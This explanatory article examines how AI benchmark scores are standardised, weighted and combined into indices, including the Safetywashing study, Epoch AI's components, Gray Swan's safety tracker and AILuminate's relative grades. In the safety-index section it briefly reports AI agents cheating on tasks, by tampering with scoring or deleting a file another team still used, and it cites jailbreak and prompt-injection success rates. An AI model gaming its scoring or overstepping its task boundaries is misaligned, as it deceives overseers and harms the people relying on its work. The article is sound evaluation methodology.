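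Psychologists call this range restriction. A university that admits only applicants with high entrance exam scores can compare those scores with later grades only for the students it admitted, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called judging an exam by its predictions within the selected group a "time-honoured fallacy". A university can correct the correlation because it knows the spread of scores among all its applicants. No such full group exists for AI models, so nobody can say what the corrected correlation should be.

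Selection can also be indirect, a term that *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* uses for selection on a third variable related to the scores. A pool limited to recent or expensive models is restricted in this way. Selecting models on an average that includes both benchmarks lowers the correlation further, because a model that is weak on one qualifies only if it is strong on the other. If the correlation starts at 0.8 and selection halves the standard deviation of the average, the correlation falls to 0.38. It falls to zero if the standard deviation shrinks to a third of its original value, and becomes negative if it shrinks more.

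Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found that rank correlations were nearly as high between categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. The median correlation was 0.68 for pairs of benchmarks from different categories, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, and 0.73 for all pairs. As a rough guide, using the formula gives a drop from 0.73 to 0.47 in a pool of models with half the spread.

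These correlations are higher when the models' release dates span a wide range, as Epoch AI points out, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while its data for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024. Each correlation uses only the models with scores on both tests, sometimes as few as five, so a difference between two pairs' correlations may partly reflect different sets of models.

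Range restriction also reduces the share of variance that the first component accounts for. If $K$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, that share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If every pair of 12 benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first principal component explains 82 per cent of the variance in standardised scores when $r$ is 0.8 and 59 per cent when $r$ is 0.55. A fall of that size could lead a researcher to conclude that AI abilities had become more specialised, when the only change was the removal of weak models from the pool.

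### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest published use of a component score. It examines whether benchmarks sold as tests of safety mostly measure capability. If they do, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common sense, and calculated a component score for each model. They did this separately for 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The component accounted for 78.3 per cent of the variance among the base models and 70.8 per cent among the chat models. The chat figure is close to the 70.2 per cent that the formula for equal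 correlations gives for 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675.

They calculated the rank correlation between the component scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models |
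|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.642 | 0.787 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 0.166 | 0.578 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.308 | −0.373 |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.792 | −0.314 |
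| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.656 | −0.668 |

Ren and colleagues use the chat results by default and report that their analysis "does not change markedly" with base models. That is fair for QuALITY, TruthfulQA and sycophancy. For MT-Bench, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.787 and 0.642, which is only about one standard error with so few models. Both figures are far above 0.40.

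The claim is harder to accept for other benchmarks. IFEval moves from well below the threshold to well above it. BBQ's correlation changes sign, although both values are weak enough to count as low. On human jailbreaks, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. Resistance to these attacks is only weakly related to capability among chat models, but more capable base models are clearly easier to exploit.

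These gaps don't isolate the effect of the pool, because chat training also changes the models. For example, it often teaches them to refuse harmful requests, which affects their jailbreak scores. A cleaner test would use one type of model and remove the smallest or oldest from the pool. The chat models range from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon with 180 billion, so removing some of them could change the correlations considerably.

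The component scores can't be compared between the two pools either, because each pool has its own means, SDs and weights. The base version of Llama-2 70B scores 2.10 in its pool and the chat version scores 1.21 in the other, but this doesn't show that chat training made the model less capable. To place GPT-4o among the open models, Ren and colleagues recalculated every model's score with GPT-4o in the pool, and also had to drop two benchmarks.

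Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) have since extended this work in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a larger study that tested 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks directly instead of using a component score. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often correlated weakly.

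The open models in the study had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide would raise the correlation between almost any two capability tests. The high correlations between reasoning and knowledge tests are therefore weak evidence that the two are the same ability. The low correlations between safety benchmarks are more informative, because they appeared despite the wide range of model sizes.

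Both studies found a link between capability and scores on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. The rest can be answered from the text. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these answerable questions had a correlation of 0.768 with capability among chat models. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. They also report that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

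### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

The second principal component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined both components using the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

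The second component gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than those in random data of the same size, so Epoch AI describes it as borderline.

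It isn't clear whether Epoch AI standardised the benchmarks. According to its method note, it applied a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. It then filled in missing scores from the five most similar models and ran PCA. The note doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviations.

Without that division, a wide spread makes each point on a benchmark count for more instead of less, so adding weak models could have the opposite effect on the weights. The logit transformation also makes differences between leading models matter more on nearly saturated tests. On the logit scale, the gap between 98 and 99 per cent is more than 17 times as large as the gap between 50 and 51.

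Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may also have strengthened both components, because an estimate based on similar models tends to repeat the pattern those models already share. The Claude component also depends on how many Claude models are in the pool. Four of its top five models are successive Sonnet models, which probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. If the pool had contained only one Claude model, that profile would have contributed much less variance, and the component, which was already borderline, might have disappeared.

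### A property of AI models or of the pool

The share of variance differs widely between studies. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations from Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard, which can list the same model at several effort settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used data from the same firm and a related method, factor analysis, which is designed to separate what the benchmarks share from what is particular to each.

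| Study | Pool | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 22 models | 4 | 93% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78.3% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |

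The studies use different benchmarks as well as different pools of models, so the table can't show how much each contributes to the differences in their results. In every study, though, one dimension accounts for about half the variance or more. Krakauer puts the usual figure in human intelligence testing at 40 to 60 per cent.

Part of this dominance comes from release dates. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 per cent. But every correlation between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Models that were good for their time on one test also tended to be good for their time on the others, so the general component doesn't just separate old models from new ones.

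Zhu made a similar adjustment using factor analysis. The main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the pool shrank only from 96 to 89, but the share before adjustment rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent. Such a large change from removing seven near-copies suggests that this statistic is fragile. One likely reason is that Zhu calculated it from three overlapping factors, when the usual tests supported only one.

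Model size may explain much of the rest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses results from the Open LLM Leaderboard to argue that both the main factor and the first principal component are largely proxies for the number of parameters. If so, the component describes something real about the models in the pool, but it would be less useful for choosing between two models of the same size, because they do not differ in what it mostly measures.

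Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release period, since a buyer usually chooses among current models. This removes the influence of release dates but narrows the range of scores and leaves fewer models for estimating the weights. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, for example, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following months, and 64 per cent among four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised, but accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and usually much more.

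The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method that rates tasks by the abilities they require, makes the more basic objection that PCA and factor analysis can detect only abilities on which the pool's models differ. If every model in a pool writes fluent English, fluency accounts for no variance and no component will represent it, however important it is. The same is true of an ability that no model has. As models improve, an ability can therefore appear as a component when some of them acquire it and disappear once all of them have it. The team blames changing pools and narrow sets of tests for the different numbers of abilities researchers have reported.

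Component scores can still be useful, but they support only limited conclusions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) distinguishes two views of measurement. In the first, the test questions are a sample of everything the ability covers. In the second, the ability causes the answers, as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler. Calling a component "general capability" suggests the second view, but PCA only finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, and it would find one even if the scores had no common cause.

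Epoch AI describes two explanations that would fit much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

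Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained its models for, to see whether scores on it still correlate with general capability. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because developers don't publish their training data. The choice of pool would also matter, because old, small models would probably do badly on the new benchmark in either case. A high correlation would therefore mean more if it came from models of similar age and size.

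## Safety indices

Many safety benchmarks count failures, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, so a lower score is better and zero is perfect. The scores tend to be skewed. The safest models cluster near zero, failing a few per cent of the time, while a few others fail half the time or more. An index weights each point on a benchmark by 1/SD, so adding or dropping two or three models with very high failure rates can change a safety benchmark's weight severalfold.

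### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety tests, publishes a record of them called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

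The table gives the rates of five of the 20 models tested. The z-scores have their signs reversed, so that higher is better.

| Model | Cheating rate | z, all five | z, lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.66 | −1.26 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | −0.98 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | −1.44 | – |

With all five models in the pool, the SD is 26.1 points, and the 7.2-point gap between Astra and Neon equals 0.28 SDs. With only the three lowest-scoring models, the SD is 2.9 points and the same gap equals 2.45 SDs, so each point counts almost nine times as much.

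These five models are an extreme case, because none has a rate between 8 and 50 per cent. Gray Swan and Faisal give exact rates for seven more models, ranging from 1.1 to 44.1 per cent. In a pool of all twelve, the SD is 20.0 and the gap is 0.36 SDs. Without the two worst models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the SD is 12.4 and the gap is 0.58 SDs. Dropping them still raises the benchmark's weight by 60 per cent, but this is far less than a factor of nine.

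Suppose an index averages the cheating rate with a hypothetical second safety measure, on which Neon leads Astra by 1 SD in both pools. With all five models in the pool, Astra leads on the cheating rate by only 0.28 SD, so Neon ranks higher on the index by 0.36. With the lowest three, Astra's lead on the cheating rate is 2.45 SD, so Astra ranks higher by 0.72. The same reversal happens whenever Neon's lead on the second measure is between 0.28 and 2.45 SD.

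Neon would need a real measure on which it does better. On Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, attackers succeed against Astra 1.4 and 2.9 per cent of the time and against Neon 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. An index of those two tests and the cheating rate would put Astra first in any pool, because Astra does better than Neon on all three. Neon is more likely to do better on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. According to *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, two other Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates on that test, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, with Claude models close behind.

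When the comparison models all score well, standardising also magnifies the effect of chance, as it does on a saturated benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both have a cheating rate of 4.1 per cent, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. That interval is a quarter of an SD wide when the pool includes all five models, but 2.2 SDs wide when it includes only the three with the lowest cheating rates.

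### Measuring the rates in log-odds

One remedy is to change the scale before standardising. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Epoch AI used this logit scale before calculating its principal components. Astra's 0.8 per cent becomes −4.82 and Neon's 8.0 per cent becomes −2.44, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are at 0.04 and 0.52. The two worst models are no longer so far from the others.

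| Scale | Astra's lead over Neon, all five | Astra's lead over Neon, lowest three |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.28 SDs | 2.45 SDs |
| Log-odds | 1.19 SDs | 2.39 SDs |

Changing the pool now doubles the value of the gap instead of multiplying it by nine. If Neon leads by 1 SD on the second measure, Astra ranks first in both pools. If Neon leads by 1.5 SDs, the ranking still depends on the pool, because Neon ranks first with all five models and Astra ranks first with three.

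Log-odds scores are also sensitive to single failures when failure rates are very low. In a test of 125 runs, a second failure raises the failure rate from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent and the log-odds by 0.70, about seven times as much as an eleventh failure would raise them. A model with no failures has no log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to every model's count, but the score of a model with no failures then depends on the number of runs, and is −5.5 after 125 runs and −7.6 after 1,000.

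The choice of scale also involves a judgement about harm. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 0.8 to 8.0 per cent counts as much as a rise from 8.0 to 48 per cent. In 10,000 runs, the first rise adds 720 cases of cheating and the second about 4,000. If each case does about the same damage, percentage points are the better measure. Log-odds suit someone who considers cutting a rate from 8 to 0.8 per cent a large achievement, even though it prevents fewer cases than a modest improvement in a very bad model.

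Even the percentages depend on how the evaluator defines a failure. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards, and it reports the share of attempts that succeed. In the November 2026 contest, this share averaged 2.8 per cent and ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds over repeated attempts, assuming each attempt is independent.

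| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | 4% | 26% |
| A model at the average | 2.8% | 35% | 94% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% | 84% | 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the pattern would be similar. The average model is much closer to the best model than to the worst with one attempt, but almost level with the worst with 100. Standardising can't correct for this, so an evaluator has to decide how persistent an attacker to assume before choosing a pool.

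### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, is designed to give relative grades. The test sends a chatbot single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, and a group of specially trained models judges whether each response breaks the rules. The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each hazard, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

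The grade depends on how a chatbot's rate of violations compares with a reference. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, define the reference using "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons finds the two accessible systems that do best on the benchmark and takes the higher of their two violation rates. It then divides the chatbot's own rate by that figure:

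$$S^*=\frac{S_{\text{chatbot}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

The last two columns below show what the rules mean for two invented reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of at most 0.5 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
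| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

This reference is much steadier than a pool's mean and SD. Adding any number of very poor models leaves it unchanged, because only the best two accessible systems count. Changing the reference can't reverse the order of two chatbots, because both rates are divided by the same number. It can only move the boundaries between grades. If the reference is 2 per cent, a chatbot at 0.8 per cent is Very Good and one at 1.2 per cent is Good, but if the reference is 1 per cent, both are Good.

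Taking the worse of the two reference systems made a large difference in the first results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, of which four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. One of the Very Good systems, Gemma 2 9b, is itself accessible. Its grade means that its violation rate was at most half the reference rate, so it must have been the better of the two reference systems. If MLCommons had used Gemma alone as the reference, every $S^*$ would have at least doubled, and the other reference system would have been Fair at best instead of Good.

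The rule protects against a single odd system. AILuminate doesn't test whether answers are useful, and MLCommons accepts that a chatbot could do well by producing nothing useful, though it thinks such a system would be an outlier. If one small open model refused almost everything, the second-best system would still set the reference. Two such models would push the reference close to zero and lower most other chatbots' grades to Poor.

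The same rule can make the grades for single hazards more lenient than the overall grade. Suppose there are two hazards, and the two reference systems have violation rates of 1 and 3 per cent on the first and 3 and 1 per cent on the second. Both systems average 2 per cent, so the overall reference is 2 per cent, but the reference for each hazard is the worse rate, 3 per cent. A chatbot with a rate of 4 per cent on both hazards would be graded Good on each ($S^*$ = 1.33) but Fair overall ($S^*$ = 2).

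Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judging models the largest known source of uncertainty. They designed the judges to miss few violations, so the judges wrongly flag many safe responses. They argue that this matters less for the grades because the same bias affects the reference. This holds if the errors multiply every rate by the same factor, but if they add a similar number of percentage points to every rate, they pull all the ratios towards 1. For example, a chatbot with a true rate of 4 per cent against a reference of 1 per cent should be graded Poor. If false alarms add 1 point to both, the rates become 5 and 2 per cent, $S^*$ is 2.5, and the grade is Fair. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.4 per cent would likewise drop from Very Good to Good.

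The threshold for the Excellent grade, 0.1 per cent of responses judged unsafe, does not depend on the reference. In a test of 12,000 prompts, that is 12 responses. Judges that wrongly flagged one safe response in 500 would flag about 24 responses from a perfect chatbot, so it would miss the grade.

### When the reference changes

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference systems to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone. If the reference rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent, a chatbot whose rate stayed at 2 per cent would drop from Good to Fair, and one that stayed at 3.5 per cent would drop from Fair to Poor. If the reference rate fell to 0.2 per cent, Very Good would disappear as a separate grade, because its cutoff, half the reference rate, would equal the 0.1 per cent threshold for Excellent.

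MLCommons ties every official score to a particular release of the benchmark. A buyer who compares a Good from one release with a Good from another can't tell from the grades alone which chatbot has the lower rate of unsafe responses. A developer also can't use a higher grade in a new release as proof of progress, because the reference, the prompts or the chatbot could have changed.

A relative score can also improve because other models are worse. In the Gray Swan example, Neon has the worst z-score in the pool of three models and an above-average one in the pool of five, although it cheats in 8 per cent of runs in both. A developer that reported only the z-score could claim that its model had become safer when the only change was the addition of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to the pool.

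AILuminate's rule avoids this problem, but a relative grade can still hide a very high rate when every system does badly. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, which allowed 15 attacks, the success rate was 94.3 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 per cent against Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an evaluator applied AILuminate's formula to that test with these two as the reference systems, the reference rate would be 94.3 per cent, and an agent that attackers hijacked 90 per cent of the time would be graded Good. No agent could be graded Fair or Poor, because a Fair grade would require a rate of at least 141 per cent. MLCommons would not choose these two if safer accessible systems existed, but the formula has no limit to prevent such a result on a new hazard that nobody has learned to handle.

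Measuring a model against its own earlier performance has a similar weakness. According to MLCommons, a draft AILuminate benchmark for jailbreaks measures how much safety falls under attack. On such a measure, a chatbot whose violation rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent shows a smaller fall in safety than one whose rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, although the second is much safer under attack.

MLCommons warns that a good grade means risk similar to or lower than the reference, not freedom from risk, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) repeated the point when the benchmark launched. But MLCommons also describes Good as "the minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art, and Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help non-experts answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" These judgements require an absolute standard, whereas the reference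 rate is based on what two small open models have achieved. It could be far too high for some uses and needlessly strict for others.

There is still a good case for a moving standard. Nobody knows what rate of violations is acceptable on a set of artificial prompts, so a fixed threshold would be partly arbitrary. Developers would have little reason to improve if most systems soon passed an easy threshold, and buyers could not tell systems apart if every one failed a hard threshold. A reference based on existing systems shows what is feasible. If two freely available small models can keep violations to 1 per cent, it is hard for a large company to argue that 3 per cent is the best anyone can do. Ghosh and colleagues chose accessible systems for this reason, to reflect both careful safety training and wide availability.

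The argument for relative grades works best for comparing products and putting pressure on developers. It is weaker for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, because even the best current systems may not be good enough. An evaluator can keep the relative grades but also set an absolute maximum rate of unsafe responses, and fail any system that exceeds it, however badly the others do. AILuminate has an absolute threshold for its top grade but not for its bottom one.

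Gray Swan's tracker publishes the results of its 17 benchmarks separately, with no overall index on its main page. Readers can compare each rate with whatever limit they think is right, and testing another model doesn't change the existing rates, but readers have to weigh the hazards themselves. The cheating benchmark's score is still an average of 25 equally weighted scenarios, so a minor shortcut may count as much as serious sabotage.

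AILuminate's overall grade has the same problem on a larger scale, because it counts every violating response equally. A chatbot with 120 violations in 12,000 prompts has a rate of 1 per cent, whether all 120 are financial advice without a disclaimer or all 120 are instructions for making weapons. In the second case, it would have given dangerous answers to 12 per cent of the weapons prompts. The separate grade for that hazard should reveal this, unless the reference systems do badly on it too.

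## Fixed references and the case for a relative one

An evaluator who wants new models to leave old comparisons alone can fix the scale of each benchmark in advance. One way is to keep the pool as it stood on a certain date. Others are to measure scores from the level of random guessing up to the maximum, or between the scores of two reference models. All of these use the same formula, with a low point $l_k$ and a high point $h_k$ on benchmark $k$:

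$$s_k=\frac{x_k-l_k}{h_k-l_k}$$

As in min–max scaling, the low point cancels from the numerator when we compare two models. The gap between A and B on benchmark $k$ is $(a_k-b_k)/(h_k-l_k)$, so the benchmark's implicit weight is $1/(h_k-l_k)$. No other model's score appears in the formula, so adding a model cannot reverse the order of A and B. But the weights still depend on someone's choice of $l_k$ and $h_k$.

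### Frozen pools

An evaluator freezes a pool by calculating each benchmark's mean and SD once and using them for every later model. This fits the formula above, with the mean as the low point and the mean plus one SD as the high point. Freezing also keeps the means from drifting, which helps when some models have missing scores.

In the six-model example, A ranks above B if the evaluator freezes the pool at models A to D, but below B if the evaluator freezes it at all six. Freezing the pool makes either order permanent, but gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

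Frozen pools also go out of date. Suppose five old models scored 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 per cent on a hard benchmark and 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on an ordinary one. The SDs are 0.63 and 14.1. Two years later, model M scores 30 on the hard benchmark and 95 on the ordinary one, and model N scores 33 and 60. N's lead of 3 points on the hard benchmark equals 4.7 SDs, and M's lead of 35 points on the ordinary one equals 2.5, so N ranks first. The hard benchmark has so much weight only because the old models all scored close to zero on it, which made its SD small.

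### From chance to the maximum

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a scale that needs no comparison models. According to *Scores Normalization*, the scale ran from the score a model would get by guessing at random to a perfect score. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gets 25 per cent. A raw score of 60 per cent becomes (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 46.67 per cent.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its expected score is $k+(1-k)c$. Subtracting $c$ and dividing by $1-c$ leaves $k$, the share it knows. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, because they can often rule out some options before guessing.

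The correction changes the weights. On IFEval and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a model can't score points by guessing, so the low point is zero and a raw point counts as one point. On GPQA, a raw point counts as 1.33 points. MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, has three parts with two, five and three options per question, where a raw point counts as 2, 1.25 and 1.5 points respectively.

These differences are large enough to reverse the order of two models. Suppose X scores 40 on GPQA and 70 on IFEval, and Y scores 50 and 58. X has the higher plain average, 55 to 54. The correction lowers X's GPQA score to 20 and Y's to 33.3 but leaves their IFEval scores unchanged, so Y then leads by 45.7 to 45.

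Hugging Face set any score below chance to zero, which hides differences between models that do worse than guessing. It also slightly inflates the average score of models that guess. On a test of 200 four-option questions, a pure guesser's score typically varies by about 3 points either side of 25%. Because the rule raises unlucky scores to zero but doesn't lower lucky ones, the guesser's corrected score averages about 1.6 instead of zero.

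On this scale, a saturated benchmark has little influence on the order of the leading models, but with z-scores it can have a lot. The drawback is that benchmarks with widely spread scores affect the ranking most, which is why HELM at first avoided plain averages.

### Between two reference scores

Reflection, the company that developed the Beam language model, based its lower and upper references on other models' performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the lower reference as a model that Beam should at least match and the upper as a stronger model that served as the current target. A score equal to the lower reference becomes 0, and one equal to the upper becomes 1. Reflection did not clip values outside that range. It then averaged the results within each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and averaged the category scores.

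The choice of references can decide which model ranks first. In the six-model example, A scores 90 and 40 on the two benchmarks, and B scores 84 and 50. If A is the upper reference, its index is 1 by definition. With E as the lower reference, the gaps between the references are 50 and 35 points, and B ranks above A with an index of 1.08. With D as the lower reference, the gaps are 4 and 10 points, and B ranks below A with an index of 0.75.

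As development progressed, Reflection replaced the upper reference with stronger models. It warns that overall scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. The following invented scores for two versions of a model show why. The lower reference is 40 on both benchmarks. The upper reference starts at 60 on both, then rises to 62 on the first and 80 on the second when a stronger model replaces it.

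| Version | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Index, old upper reference | Index, new upper reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 56 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Y | 55 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Both indices fall and Y overtakes X, although neither version has changed. The new reference doubled the gap on benchmark 2, where X is ahead, and hardly changed it on benchmark 1. Reflection used the overall score to compare versions of Beam and as a target for improvement, so a team that discarded Y under the old reference would have kept it under the new one.

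The weight $1/(h_k-l_k)$ grows without limit as the reference scores get closer, so when the gap is small, errors in measuring the references can change the weight a lot. Suppose both reference models take a benchmark of 400 tasks once and score around 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A true gap of 10 points could easily be measured as 7, which would make the benchmark's weight 43 per cent too high. Reflection calculated confidence intervals by resampling the tasks 10,000 times with the references fixed, and notes that these intervals leave out uncertainty in the references.

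The gap can be negative, because a model that is stronger overall may be weaker on one benchmark. With C as the lower reference and B as the upper, the gap on benchmark 1 is 84 − 88, or −4 points. A model would then lower its index by solving more of benchmark 1's tasks. An evaluator who uses two reference models has to check every benchmark for a negative gap.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a set of 18 tasks, scores models relative to a baseline model called Flash. A score of 1 means that a model is level with Flash, and 1.08 means that it has closed 8 per cent of the gap between Flash and a panel of human solutions. If Flash is less than 0.10 from the top of a task's scale, the model gets credit only for the raw difference, up to 0.10 either way. This rule prevents small gaps from creating enormous weights, but it causes a jump in scores at the 0.10 threshold. Beating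 Flash by 0.05 adds 0.45 to a model's score on a task where Flash scores 0.89, but only 0.05 where Flash scores 0.91.

The benchmark also shows the risk of relying on one reference solution. One task asks whether momentum affects tennis matches. Ten of eleven prize-winning human papers concluded that it does. The eleventh, which the benchmark's developers had reproduced as their reference, concluded that it doesn't. With all eleven papers on the panel, a model scores 0.909 for agreeing with the majority and 0.091 for agreeing with the original reference.

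### How Artificial Analysis combines Elo ratings and percentages

The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1, uses fixed scales throughout. Eight of its nine evaluations produce percentages or shares, which have natural limits of 0 and 100 per cent. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating, divides by 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The table shows, for each of four evaluations, how large a lead a model needs to gain one point on the index, which runs from 0 to 100.

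| Evaluation | Explicit weight | Lead worth one index point |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 20 percentage points |

AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode have the same explicit weight, but 20 Elo points on AA-Briefcase count as much as one percentage point on FrontierCode only because Artificial Analysis chose a divisor of 2000. Suppose model P leads model Q by 200 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, trails by 16 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, and ties on the other benchmarks. P gains 1.5 index points from AA-Briefcase and loses 1.6 from Terminal-Bench, so Q ranks higher. If the divisor were 1500, P would gain 2.0 points from AA-Briefcase and rank higher. Artificial Analysis says it may update these settings as models improve, so that the index continues to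 distinguish between them.

Elo ratings raise a further problem, because comparisons with new models can change the ratings of old ones. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps the index scores of old models stable, but the frozen ratings come from different dates. Suppose M joins in October with a rating of 1400 and N joins in November with 1410. If later comparisons move M to 1430 and N to 1405, the index still gives N the higher score on AA-Briefcase. Raschka points out in *aa intelligence index* that the ratings on Artificial Analysis's page can keep changing, so an average of a model's category scores may not match its official total.

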